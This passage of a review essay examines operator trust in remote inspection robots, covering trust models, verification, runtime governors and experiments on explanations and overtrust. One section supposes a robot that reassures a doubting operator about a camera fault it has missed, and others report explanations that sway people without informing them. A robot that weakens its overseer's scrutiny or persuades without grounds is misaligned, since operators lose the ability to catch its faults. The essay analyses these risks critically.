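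Real trust has limits and does not climb or fall at a constant rate. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, allow for this with what they call a switched linear model. In its simpler version, which they found sufficient, trust at the next time step is

T[k+1] = A × T[k] + B × P[k] + G × w

where

- T[k] is the operator's trust at step k, between 0 and 100%;
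- P[k] is the robots' recent performance minus a benchmark from the session so far, so that it is negative when they are doing badly;
- w stands for the surroundings, which the researchers hold constant during a mission and set to 1;
- A is the share of present trust that carries over to the next step;
- B is how strongly performance moves trust;
- G is how strongly the surroundings push trust up or down.

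The model is "switched" because A, B and G take one set of values when P is negative and another when it is zero or positive. An ordinary linear model has only one set, so it cannot represent someone who loses trust quickly and regains it slowly. Four more sets apply only at the ends of the scale, where they keep trust between 0 and 100%.

To find the values, Williams and colleagues recruited 51 people to supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres wide. Participants chose how far apart the robots spread. A wider formation covered the ground faster but was worse at detecting survivors. Participants also did subtraction problems and reported any change in their trust in steps of 5 points. If they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused. The team fitted the model to data from the first full session and tested it on data from the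 second.

The researchers then grouped people by their two values of A. If performance stays constant, trust drifts towards a resting level, and 1 − A is the share of the remaining distance it covers at each step. The published values for the three groups give the following rates:

| Group | People | Rate when the robots do badly | Rate when the robots do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 29 | 0.2% per step | 0.3% per step |
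| Pessimistic | 16 | 1.2% per step | 0.3% per step |
| Optimistic | 4 | 0.4% per step | 2.9% per step |

Pessimists thus adjust about four times as fast in bad spells as in good ones, and optimists do the reverse. The head counts are reconstructed from the published shares of roughly 59%, 33% and 8%. Those shares fit 49 people, not 51, and Williams and colleagues do not mention excluding anyone.

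The group models had a smaller worst-case error on the second session than a single model for the whole population. For pessimists and optimists, it was also smaller than with models fitted to each individual, which the researchers attributed to the individual models fitting the first session too closely. But if each group's figure covers only its own members, the worst error among four people is likely to be smaller than the worst among 49, whichever model is used.

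The values of B for pessimists are also odd. They are negative, so the model predicts that within a good or bad spell, better performance slightly lowers trust. This suggests the equation describes how people moved the reporting control better than it explains why they moved it. Williams and colleagues believe the group models could predict a new operator's trust with little questioning. However, they tested only people whose first session they had already used, so they have not yet shown this. They also have not shown how to tell early on which group a new operator belongs to.

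### Trust satisficing

Webb and Hunt combine measurement and adjustment in a loop they call trust satisficing, which keeps trust good enough for the task at hand. They break trust into capability, predictability and integrity, and they expect the amount of trust needed to change during a mission. An unreliable drone near civilians needs far more trust than a slow robot mapping an empty building.

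Before the mission, the team surveys the operators' trust, explains how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail, and agrees on when the level of autonomy will change. During the mission the loop runs as follows:

1. The system collects indirect signs of trust, such as manual overrides, delegated tasks, response times and, where available, bodily signals.
2. It combines them into an estimate with a Bayesian belief network, a set of linked probabilities that connects things it can observe to things it cannot.
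3. It compares the estimate with what the current task requires.
4. If trust is too low, the robot tries to repair or build it, for instance with an apology or explanation. If trust looks too high for the robot's abilities, the robot "dampens" it with a timely warning about its limits. The team can also lower the amount of trust the task requires, by giving the human more control.

Afterwards the team reviews the logs and asks whether another response would have worked better.

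On an inspection round, a robot might walk a familiar corridor alone and then reach a pipe with a suspected leak. The operator may trust the robot as much as before, but the task now requires more trust, so the loop would give the operator some of the control. Variable autonomy is therefore a way to manage trust as well as a safeguard for operators who want to stay in charge.

Webb and Hunt pay special attention to swift trust, the provisional trust people give teammates they have never worked with. A contractor sent to an unfamiliar plant, or a fire crew with a borrowed robot, has no time to develop any other kind. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and Baber, 2024) studied it in teams of one person and two robots. *Ad hoc mobile human-robot teams for inspection*, a short account of the experiment, describes people searching an area by scanning codes, as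 if inspecting a building after a fire, until the experimenters interrupted communications. Webb and Hunt quote one participant's reaction to an unresponsive robot: "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead."

Webb and Hunt describe related work with 22 participants in which changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Tracking this match could give early warning of falling trust in a team on the ground, but it has no obvious use for a remote operator, who shares no space with the robot. A borrowed operator would also lack the hours of personal data that the physiological models seem to need.

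Webb and Hunt have proposed the full loop but not tested it. Researchers have tried simpler ones. In *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, Pang and Liu (2020) had a simulated robot swarm use a model of human trust to adjust its motion during sudden changes of task. Task performance and trust scores both rose in a study with 50 volunteers, but higher trust scores count as success only if trust was too low to begin with.

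Webb and Hunt's scheme has a similar gap. The loop compares the operator's trust with what the task demands, but calibration means comparing it with what the robot can do. An operator may trust a robot enough to send it up a staircase it cannot climb. Dampening is meant to catch such cases, but it can do so only if the loop includes the robot's real chance of success on that staircase, which cannot be obtained by measuring the operator.

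### Measuring reliance in place of trust

Many studies meant to measure trust measure behavior instead. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) note that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance differently but test them in largely the same way, often by counting how many times a person follows the machine's advice.

Trust and reliance moved together for Muir and Moray's operators, but a literature review by Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found a low average correlation between the two across people. Those who trust automation more therefore do not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

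Ranes and colleagues found the same gap among 17 military aviators. The aviators handled four tasks at once in a simulator and could switch on automation for each, with a reliability of 70% or 90%. Using the automation improved their scores, but neither their general willingness to trust technology nor their stated trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to follow its prompts when their workload was high, and more likely to switch it on unprompted for tasks that kept changing. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use, but a monitor that estimated trust from the aviators' behaviour would probably have counted the effects of a high workload as trust.

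One response is to manage reliance directly instead of trust. If a camera misreads one gauge in ten and an operator stops opening its source images, the site has a problem regardless of how much the operator trusts the camera. The software can detect this change in behavior without any sensors. On present evidence, this approach seems more practical for day-to-day supervision.

Asking operators about trust is still useful because counts of accepted readings do not reveal why operators accept them. Two operators may both accept readings unchecked, one because the robot has impressed them and the other because three alarms are sounding at once. The first needs a reminder of the robot's error rate, and the second needs fewer tasks. A short question about trust at the end of a shift might distinguish the two cases.

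Benk and Sokol criticize the goal of calibrating trust as well as the way trust is measured. They argue that calibration makes sense when the options and outcomes are known and somebody can say whether the machine was right. In many real decisions, people do not know all the possible outcomes or are still working out what they want. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI which of two paths is shorter. The AI answers correctly, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is hurt. The hiker's trust matched the AI's accuracy, but nobody had asked whether the shorter path was the right thing to look for.

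Inspection includes both kinds of decision. A pressure gauge has a true value, so an operator's trust in the robot's readings can be too high or too low. Whether a faint hiss justifies shutting down a compressor depends on the cost of a stoppage, the age of the seals and how long a repair crew would take to arrive. Knowing how far to trust the acoustic sensor answers only a small part of that question. Benk and Sokol would have AI help people work out the goals and alternatives too, although they concede that judging a decision by its process is hard when the outcome is an injury. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and the case for calibrating trust in routine readings largely survives their argument.

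### When the robot steers its supervisor

It is more worrying when the robot acts on its estimate of the operator's trust. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues report that most trust models based on robot performance are used to adjust the robot so that people will act trustingly towards it. Muir and Moray found that operators watched automation less when they trusted it more, so a robot that raises operators' trust may also reduce how closely they supervise it.

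Suppose a knock has shifted the robot's camera and the robot has not detected it. The operator notices that the pictures look slightly wrong and starts overriding the robot's choices. The robot's estimate of its reliability is still high, so its software classifies the operator's doubt as undertrust and responds with reassurance. That could lead the only person who has noticed the fault to ignore it.

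Supporters of trust management can reply that a robot should lower people's trust as well as raise it. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues describe trust-POMDP, a planning method that treats trust as something the robot cannot observe directly. The robot chooses actions that raise trust when people rely on it too little and lower it when they rely on it too much. Williams and colleagues likewise want a future system to guide trust towards an "appropriate equilibrium". But adjusting trust in both directions does not help with the shifted camera, because the robot has to know its own reliability to tell whether trust should rise or fall.

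A better reply is to change the robot's behavior rather than the operator's attitude. When the operator's trust doesn't match the task, the robot can slow down, ask for help or hand over control, as Webb and Hunt also propose. The operator's doubts then lead to more human control. This works well over a good connection, but less well for an underwater vehicle with a four-second round-trip signal delay, because its operator cannot take over fine movements.

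The site can also estimate the robot's reliability from independent evidence, such as a technician's spot checks or records of tests on the same model, and show the operator the result. An operator who sees that the last fifty checks found six misread gauges can adjust their trust without being steered. But someone has to produce that evidence for each task and set of conditions, and again whenever the software changes.

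## The view that safety should rest on verified software

Some engineers think the safety of a robot beyond human reach should rest mainly on independent evidence about it. They want people to check its decisions in advance and simple software to keep checking them during the mission. An operator may still watch, but the robot should avoid causing harm even when the operator is looking elsewhere.

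This view is most persuasive where an operator could not intervene in time. If an underwater vehicle on an acoustic link drifts towards a pipeline, the operator's stop command may arrive seconds too late. Even with a good connection, an operator may have stopped watching the screen after many uneventful rounds, whereas a stop rule on board the robot still works as fast as it did at the start.

Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use in Hazardous Environments*, add that handing decisions to software gives engineers an opportunity to examine how a program chooses. They wrote this white paper for RAIN, the British nuclear robotics programme, and three of them worked for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the industry's regulator. However, a short list of explicit rules is far easier to check than a neural network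 that has learned its behaviour from data.

### Three ways to check a robot

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a description of a system has a stated property. For robots, researchers most often use a form called model checking. Engineers write a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings, and a program explores every situation the model can reach. The program cannot find a problem that the engineers left out of the model.

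Simulation can run the robot's real code in a virtual world with weight and friction, but it covers only a sample of what might happen. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study in which even a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of 33 software bugs from a robot's field test. Physical tests are the most realistic, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers can run only a few.

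In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2020) apply all three methods to the same requirement. If the results disagree, they look for the mistake in the models, the requirement or the tests, correct it and repeat. They tried this on a factory robot that passes a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only when its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. The researchers wanted to know how often the handover succeeds.

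| Check, in the order they did it | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| First formal model | almost 100% |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Physical tests, 100 handovers with ten volunteers | 88% |
| Corrected simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Corrected formal model | 88.0% |

The first formal model was too optimistic because it let the sensors retry for up to 100 seconds, and because nobody had considered that the robot might drop the leg. The simulation showed the robot dropping it in 20% of runs, which was too often. When the researchers tested the real gripper separately, it failed 3 times in 100. In one of 500 runs of the corrected simulation, the control program lost contact with the software that plans the arm's movements and crashed, a fault the physical tests had never shown.

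The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the model assumes a person who always does the right thing, its final answer comes down to multiplying four success rates, for the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the planning software:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three rates come from the physical tests, so the model's result was bound to be close to the physical one. With a hundred handovers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%, so the robot still misses the 95% target the researchers had set for a factory. Combining the methods was useful mainly because it uncovered the dropped legs and the crash.

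Another requirement shows how a proof can depend on the model's assumptions. The robot must not let go if the person is not ready. The model checker gave this a probability of 1, but the model assumed that the sensors never mistake an unready person for a ready one. Webster and colleagues had seen no such mistake in the physical tests, but every volunteer was ready, so none could have occurred. The simulated person was also ready in all 500 runs. None of the three methods therefore covered an unready person whom the sensors misread as ready. Formal verification does at least require engineers to write such assumptions down, and they could test this one by asking volunteers to look away.

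### Monitors and governors

Checks made before a mission also assume that the site will stay as the engineers described it. Runtime monitors keep checking the robot during the mission. When it breaks a rule, a monitor can record the violation, alert the operator or intervene. Engineers call this last response runtime enforcement. Luckcuck and colleagues want the monitor to be simpler and easier to analyse than the software it watches. They suggest running it on separate hardware so that one fault cannot disable both.

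Supporters of this view would also never connect a learned component directly to the motors. Between the two, they would put a program that is easier to analyse, which they call a governor. Suppose a neural network computes a speed and direction from camera images. The governor passes the command to the motors only if it is within fixed limits, such as a top speed or a minimum distance from a wall. Engineers don't have to predict every path the network might produce, as long as they can verify the governor.

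The limits still apply when a supplier replaces the network, which partly addresses the worry that an update can change the machine. But the new network may behave in ways that the limits do not cover. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore ask engineers to assess every modification against the original design and its evidence. They would avoid software that keeps learning after deployment unless it is absolutely necessary.

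The limits themselves need care. One suggestion in the white paper is a software buffer zone that stops the robot before it reaches a physical barrier. The zone has to be at least as wide as the robot's stopping distance,

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres.

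### One nuclear safety rule, from words to proof

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a governor of this kind for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. The robot's main control system uses standard, unverified navigation packages from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting robot software. It estimates the robot's position from laser scans, plans a path and issues speed commands. A separate safety system also receives the laser scans. An override program sits between the control system and the wheels, and replaces every speed command with zero if the safety system signals a stop.

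The safety system enforces a single rule: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately. To turn the rule into logic, the researchers used FRET, a NASA tool that accepts requirements in a restricted form of English. Writing requirements precisely is often much of the work. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, recount how 14 plain-language requirements for an aircraft engine controller grew into 42 formal ones. For the inspection robot, FRET produced

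G (too_close → F stopped)

G means "at all times" and F means "eventually", so the formula requires that whenever the robot is too close, it eventually stops. The formula leaves out "immediately" because the researchers' model checker cannot handle explicit times. A robot could therefore satisfy the formula even if it stopped only after hitting the wall.

With the reaction time and brakes in the example above, a robot could stop within 5 centimetres only if it was moving at 0.2 metres per second or less.

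The safety system is a program with one plan. If it holds the belief "too close", it sends the stop command and adds the belief "stopped". A belief here is just an entry in the program's memory. Benjumea and colleagues checked the parts of the design in different ways:

| Part | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety program | Model checking | If it believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped |
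| Override program | Mathematical proof about a model of its logic | After a stop request, it sends only zero-speed commands; otherwise it passes commands on unchanged |
| Whole robot | Simulation and laboratory tests | In the laboratory, it stopped whenever it detected an obstacle within the limit |

The first result is about the program's beliefs. It would hold even if the brakes had failed, because the program adds "stopped" to its beliefs without measuring the wheels. The check itself may also be flawed. In the code printed in the paper, the simulated surroundings sometimes signal that the robot has stopped, but never that it is too close. A rule of the form "if A, then B" is automatically true when A never happens, so the check would pass whatever the program did, unless the full code supplies the missing signal.

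The proof about the override program has a similar gap. Benjumea and colleagues proved properties of a model written in Dafny, a language designed for proofs, but the robot runs a Python version. They describe the Python version as letting the robot resume driving once stop signals cease, whereas the Dafny model first requires a message that cancels the stop.

The physical tests cover some of what the proofs leave out. In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety program stopped the robot so often that the researchers adjusted the path planner, and the program still had to intervene several times after that. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels while the robot was driving, and it stopped in every case. They don't report how many trials they ran, so readers cannot estimate the chance of failure from these tests.

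The two systems also share a laser scanner and a computer, although the researchers want to separate them in a final version. If the scanner misses a thin cable, neither system will react to it. Benjumea and colleagues add that stopping is not always safe, for example if the robot halts beside a hazard. At a staffed site someone might fetch it, but in a sealed cell the robot could stand in high radiation until its electronics failed. Designers of a robot nobody can reach therefore need to verify how it moves away from hazards as well as how it stops.

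### What the nuclear white paper recommends

Luckcuck and colleagues would introduce autonomy in stages. A site starts with a remotely controlled robot and automates small groups of tasks, one group at a time. This keeps each step small enough to verify and lets operators build confidence slowly. For decisions that are important to safety, the software can at first only make recommendations, so that engineers can compare them with the operator's choices before it controls anything.

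Developers should define what must be true before each task starts, what should be true afterwards, how the task could fail and what the robot does then. The definition for photographing a valve might require a known position and enough light at the start, and a sharp image of the right valve at the end. If the image is blurred, the robot might try twice more and then report the valve as uninspected. Engineers can verify the software against such a definition, and operators can read it to learn what the robot cannot do.

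If a robot has unpredictable components, verified monitors should keep it within a behavioural envelope, a set of limits on what it may do. Luckcuck and colleagues want operators to understand this envelope so that they can notice when the robot leaves it. An operator who knows that the robot should never exceed walking pace or enter a marked area can recognise a fault without knowing anything about neural networks. For people who want operators to know the machine, the envelope gives operators something stable to learn, even when the software changes.

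The white paper recommends remote control as a backup. The communication link then becomes part of the safety system, so developers have to show that it is adequately safe too. This is hard for many inspection robots. Thick walls can block the radio just when the software fails, and under water an acoustic link is too slow for steering. The backup there might be a single command to surface, which is no use under ice.

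Luckcuck and colleagues say that strong verification also helps establish users' trust, but they cite no study that measured this. A formula may not reassure many operators. The expert operators whom Louca and colleagues interviewed did put a high value on testing in software, then on a mock-up and then on site, which is close to the corroborative approach. Supporters of verification can reply that a proof makes a robot more trustworthy whatever anyone thinks of it, but operators may leave a safe robot unused if they distrust it. Operators who hear that a robot is "verified" may also assume that this covers its gauge readings as well as its stop rule. The white paper asks developers to demonstrate users' competence and confidence with a new remotely controlled system, which means testing the users as well as the robot.

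### Updating the risks during a mission

Some risks depend on conditions that engineers cannot know before the robot arrives. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that lets the robot update its estimates and repeat part of the verification as it works. The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that inspects the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. If marine growth hides a chain, the vehicle can clean it with a water jet. Each attempt may succeed, fail or, very rarely, wreck the chain or the vehicle.

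Failed cleaning is common enough to learn from directly. The vehicle starts with an expected failure rate and combines it with what it observes:

new rate = (t₀ × r₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Here r₀ is the failure rate expected beforehand, t₀ is the observation time that expectation is worth, and n is the number of failures seen in time t. Experts rarely agree on exact values, so Zhao and colleagues use ranges. In an invented example, experts expect 0.01 to 0.02 failures per minute and treat this as worth 10 to 20 minutes of observation. The vehicle then fails once in 20 minutes of cleaning. The lowest new estimate is (20 × 0.01 + 1) / 40 = 0.03 failures per minute, and the highest is (10 × 0.02 + 1) / 30 = 0.04.

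Serious damage needs different treatment because it should never have happened to the vehicle before. Zhao and colleagues ask only for rough beliefs about its rate. In their example, there is about an 88% chance that the rate is below a very low level, a 10% chance that it is up to roughly ten times that level, and a 2% chance that it is higher. Each period without damage makes the high rates less plausible. The method then finds the lowest and highest estimates consistent with those beliefs.

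The vehicle puts these ranges into a model of the rest of the mission and checks each possible plan. A plan passes if the risk of mission failure, which here means serious damage, is at most 5% and the battery has enough energy left to complete it. The vehicle then picks a passing plan that cleans the most chains.

In a simulated mission with six chains, the third one needed cleaning, and the vehicle had eight possible plans. All eight passed at first, so it chose the one that cleaned the most chains. The attempt failed, which used energy and raised the estimated failure rate. Seven plans still passed, and the vehicle chose one of the three that tied for cleaning the most chains. That attempt also failed, after which only five plans passed, and the third attempt succeeded. If no plan had passed, the vehicle would have left the chain for another mission.

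This suits a vehicle on a slow link, because it can decide whether to try again without waiting for its operator. But the evidence so far is a demonstration in simulation. The model treats the rates for travelling and inspecting as known and fixed, so a strong current could make its predictions wrong. It also assumes that the vehicle identifies its current state correctly. If the camera mistakes a thin layer of growth for clean metal, the vehicle will record a false success and learn from it.

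### Perception and other present limits

Mistakes of this kind are hard to rule out because nobody can define "corroded" as exactly as "within 5 centimetres". Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) list how to specify perception among the open problems in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report that grew out of a 2024 workshop with 30 participants. They point out that how serious an error is depends on the situation. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign only stops unnecessarily, but one that mistakes it for a speed limit sign could cause a crash.

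Engineers can still check some properties of a neural network. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest measuring its worst-case error rate and testing whether small changes to an image alter its output. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that uses a neural network to interpret sonar as it follows pipes or cables. Its developers have verified aspects of the network and the complete control loop, but uncertainty about the vehicle's surroundings remains an open problem.

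When perception goes wrong, a governor can limit only the harm that the robot causes by moving. A robot that never touches anything can still report a cracked weld as sound. For inspection, that may be the more dangerous failure, and a stop rule does not prevent it, so the plant owner needs separate evidence of how accurate the findings are.

It is also unclear how to combine evidence from different methods. Farrell and colleagues ask whether a proof, a simulation and a field test give different degrees of confidence, and whether anyone can combine these into a single figure. Engineers may not even be sure that the three methods tested the same property, as the handover robot showed. Most autonomous systems in use today avoid the hardest cases by working in tightly restricted settings, such as closed warehouses. An inspection robot would have similar conditions in a mapped plant room, but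 not on a platform after a storm.

The workshop's participants expected slow progress. In their roadmap, they expected shared test cases and standard templates for safety evidence within ten years, reusable patterns for safety cases in 10 to 20 years, and robots that verify themselves, along with broad acceptance by regulators, in more than 20 years. These are rough judgements from specialists, and some parts may arrive sooner, since Zhao and colleagues' vehicle already rechecks its own plans in simulation. Farrell and colleagues still consider it an open problem to show that autonomy is acceptably safe for nuclear inspection.

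## Does distance lower trust, and do explanations correct it?

Until engineers can show that an autonomous robot is safe enough, its operators have to judge for themselves how much to trust it. There is little evidence that distance itself lowers trust, but researchers in offshore robotics often assume it does, and some have designed explanations and talking interfaces to compensate. If this assumption is right, the main danger is that operators leave good robots unused. But operators may also trust bad robots, as people did in one of the best-known experiments on trust in robots.

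### Where the claim comes from

Much of this work comes from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. In a position paper on supervising teams of robots on offshore platforms, Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) state that people generally trust remote robots less than nearby ones, and cite one experiment. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) repeat the claim in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* and cite three works. Two are the same experiment and an earlier paper by Hastie and others on command interfaces. The third is *A novel inspection robot for nuclear station steam generator secondary side with self-localization*, an odd source for a claim about trust. Its first author is Li, so the citation may have been meant for a survey by a different Li that addresses the question.

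Both papers cite an experiment by Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2008), *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction*, in which people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a video display. People readily greeted and cooperated with the robot in both cases, but they were more likely to carry out an unusual instruction when it was in the room. Whether they carried out that instruction was apparently the experiment's measure of trust.

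This study compares a robot in the room with a robot on a screen, which is not the same as comparing a nearby robot with a distant one. Its measure also does not closely match an operator's job, because the participants took instructions from the robot, whereas an operator instructs the robot and decides whether to believe what it sends back.

Kidd and Breazeal (2004), in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, had already run a similar comparison. Half of their 82 participants sat across a table from a robot. The other half saw the same robot on a television in the same position, while the robot itself stood in the next room. After four or five minutes with the robot, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of eight scales, including trustworthiness and reliability. With about 41 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, one smaller than about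 0.6 standard deviations.

The wider literature tends to support Bainbridge and colleagues. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments and concluded that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression when they were in the room than when they were on a screen. People responded no differently to a real robot shown on a screen than to an animated character on a screen. Li therefore thinks presence matters more than having a body. Kidd and Breazeal had concluded the opposite, because in another of their experiments people rated a robot as more credible than its animated copy.

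An operator at a console rarely sees the robot, only its camera feed, and the feed can also affect opinions of the robot. In *Investigating Human Perceptions of Robot Capabilities in Remote Human-Robot Team Tasks*, Canning, Donahue and Scheutz had 24 people supervise two robots at once through their cameras. One robot was real and the other was a simulated copy in a simulated version of the same room, but nobody told the participants this. The robots performed equally well, yet people rated the real one higher for usefulness (4.5 against 3.4 on a nine-point scale) and for collaboration (4.8 against 3.5). The real robot's more realistic picture may explain the difference. However, its picture was always at the top of the screen and participants always rated it first, so position or order could also explain some of the difference.

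These experiments support the claim that people often respond less favourably to a robot on a screen than to one in the room. They don't test whether distance itself lowers trust, because none of them moved the robot further away while keeping the screen and the information the same. For an operator, poorer information is probably the bigger problem. A remote operator may not hear a grinding motor that someone standing beside the robot could.

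Distance could also affect reliance without affecting trust. An operator may reasonably let a robot climb stairs in the next room but not at a site where a stranded robot would have to be recovered by helicopter, while trusting it equally in both places.

### The mediator robot and the talking interface

Hastie and colleagues proposed using a mediator robot to raise trust in remote robots. The mediator, which talks and has a moving face, sits with the operator and passes on orders to the robots at the site. The researchers tested only how much control the operator should give the mediator.

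The 25 participants, recruited on campus, had three minutes to locate and resolve an emergency on a simulated oil rig and assess the damage. Each person did this twice. In the high-control version they chose which robots to send and where, and in the low-control version they agreed to the mediator's proposals. A hidden experimenter helped run the mediator. After each round participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire.

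Trust did not differ significantly between high and low control. Hastie and colleagues then grouped participants by which version they had tried first and found a difference on one item, how often participants expected the mediator to make errors. The median was 10% of the time for those who began with low control and 20% for those who began with high control. The researchers take this to mean that starting with low control leads to higher trust.

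That is a lot to conclude from one item. If the researchers tested all 14 items separately, they had about an even chance of finding at least one such difference by luck. Their test statistic is also too large for 25 people giving one answer each, so they seem to have counted each person's two questionnaires as coming from two people. The study had no nearby robots and no group without a mediator, so it cannot show that distance lowers trust or that a mediator restores it.

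The same researchers describe a natural-language interface called MIRIAM, which answers an operator's questions about underwater vehicles. An operator who sees a vehicle spiralling upwards can ask why and learn that it is surfacing for a GPS fix. Without that answer, the operator might suspect a fault and abort the mission. According to Hastie and colleagues, one study found that MIRIAM improved operators' situation awareness when used alongside a graphical display. This seems more useful than a higher trust score, because the operator can act on it.

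Such answers are harder to give when the link is intermittent and a vehicle's behaviour has several possible causes. Hastie and colleagues leave open whether the interface should then offer only what is certain or list all the possibilities.

### Five ways to explain a failure

Robb and colleagues tested explanations using online videos of a simulated robot inspecting a gas station, and analysed 238 sets of responses. Each person watched two successful missions for practice and five failed ones. After each video, they picked what had happened from a list and said how confident they were, then read the robot's explanation and answered again. Each person saw only one style of explanation and filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

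For a robot that stops because its battery is low, the five styles worked like this:

| Style | What the text told people | Identifying the fault | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The robot's goal | Little change | Little change |
| Action | It could not follow its path | No significant change | Little change |
| Action and history | It set off, slowed down and stopped | No significant change | Rose |
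| Cause | It could not follow its path because its power was low | Improved | Rose |
| Cause and history | It set off, then slowed down and stopped because its power was low | Improved | Rose |

The third style gave people more to read, and they became surer of their answers without becoming more accurate. This is worrying because an overconfident operator might restart a robot that needs to return to charge. The participants were not trained operators, and Robb and colleagues think experts may prefer shorter explanations.

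Participants given the fullest explanation trusted the robot most, and significantly more than those given the control text or the action alone. Robb and colleagues conclude that explanations can help rebuild trust after an error. But they measured trust only once, after the last video, so they did not observe it falling and recovering. Every group also saw the same robot fail in five of seven missions, so higher trust in it isn't obviously an improvement.

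### When people follow a bad robot

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, found the opposite problem. A robot labelled as an emergency guide led each volunteer to a conference room, but for some it first went to the wrong room or drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

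All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), adds that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Only 13 people had seen the robot perform badly, so the true share who would follow it could be as low as about 75%, which is still high. The researchers suspect the robot had become an authority figure to people under time pressure. An inspection operator is less likely to see a robot that way and usually has time to open another camera view. The robot was also only a few steps away, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would overtrust a remote one.

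The result depended heavily on the setting. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task. In a computer simulation, only 12% of people followed a robot after it had taken them on a pointless detour and a crowd then ran the other way. Wagner argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that researchers should back up simulated emergencies with real-world experiments. Studies that use online videos of inspection robots presumably need the same backing.

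Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) used that simulation as the baseline for *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. They put 240 new participants through the same detour and emergency, but had the robot display a message. When the robot only asked people to follow, 22% did. The figure was 25% when it gave the empty reason that it was a robot, 32% when it called itself an emergency robot, and 44% when it claimed to know the closest exit. Only the last two differed significantly from the 12% baseline, which came from the earlier study with different people. The claim about the exit also did significantly better than the plain request.

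The two exits were actually equally far away, so the most effective message gave people no good reason to choose the robot's exit, yet it nearly quadrupled the number who did. A much longer version persuaded no more people than the short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

### Telling calibration from persuasion

An explanation calibrates trust if it helps people trust a good robot more than a bad one. To test this, researchers have to vary two things independently, the robot's reliability and the explanation. They then compare the gap in trust between the good and the bad robot with and without the explanation:

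change in gap = (good − bad, with explanation) − (good − bad, without explanation)

Suppose one robot reads 90 gauges in 100 correctly and another reads 50. Two groups of operators work with each robot, one with an explanation and one without. After some practice, each group predicts how many of its robot's next 100 readings will be right. Testing a second explanation, B, would add one more group per robot.

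| | Good robot | Bad robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings that are right | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Prediction without explanation | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| Prediction with explanation A | 85 | 75 | 10 |
| Prediction with explanation B | 85 | 55 | 30 |

Explanation A raises both predictions by 10 points, so the gap between them doesn't change. It makes people 10 points more accurate about the good robot and 10 points less accurate about the bad one. In a study that included only the good robot, it would look like a success. Explanation B widens the gap by 20 points and leaves both predictions within 5 points of the truth.

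An equal rise in trust can still help if operators underrate both robots, but praising the robots would work as well as explaining their behavior. Most trust questionnaires have no true value to compare scores with, so the gap between the two robots' scores is often the only available evidence of calibration.

Neither Robb and colleagues nor Nayyar and colleagues could apply this test, because everyone in their studies saw an equally unreliable robot. Ahmad, Bernotat and colleagues (2019) did vary reliability in *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction*, but they combined it with appearance instead of explanation. People played a memory game with help from either Pepper, a humanoid robot, or Husky, a plain wheeled one. The robot gave wrong advice either 3% or 50% of the time. People trusted Pepper more when the error rate was high and Husky more when it was low, so the difference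 in trust between the two error rates was larger for Husky.

Placing a friendly-looking mediator robot between operators and their robots carries a risk, because it may protect the reputation of a robot that performs badly. Pepper gave its advice by voice and Husky gave its advice on a screen, so the effect could have come from speech rather than looks, though a mediator robot has both.

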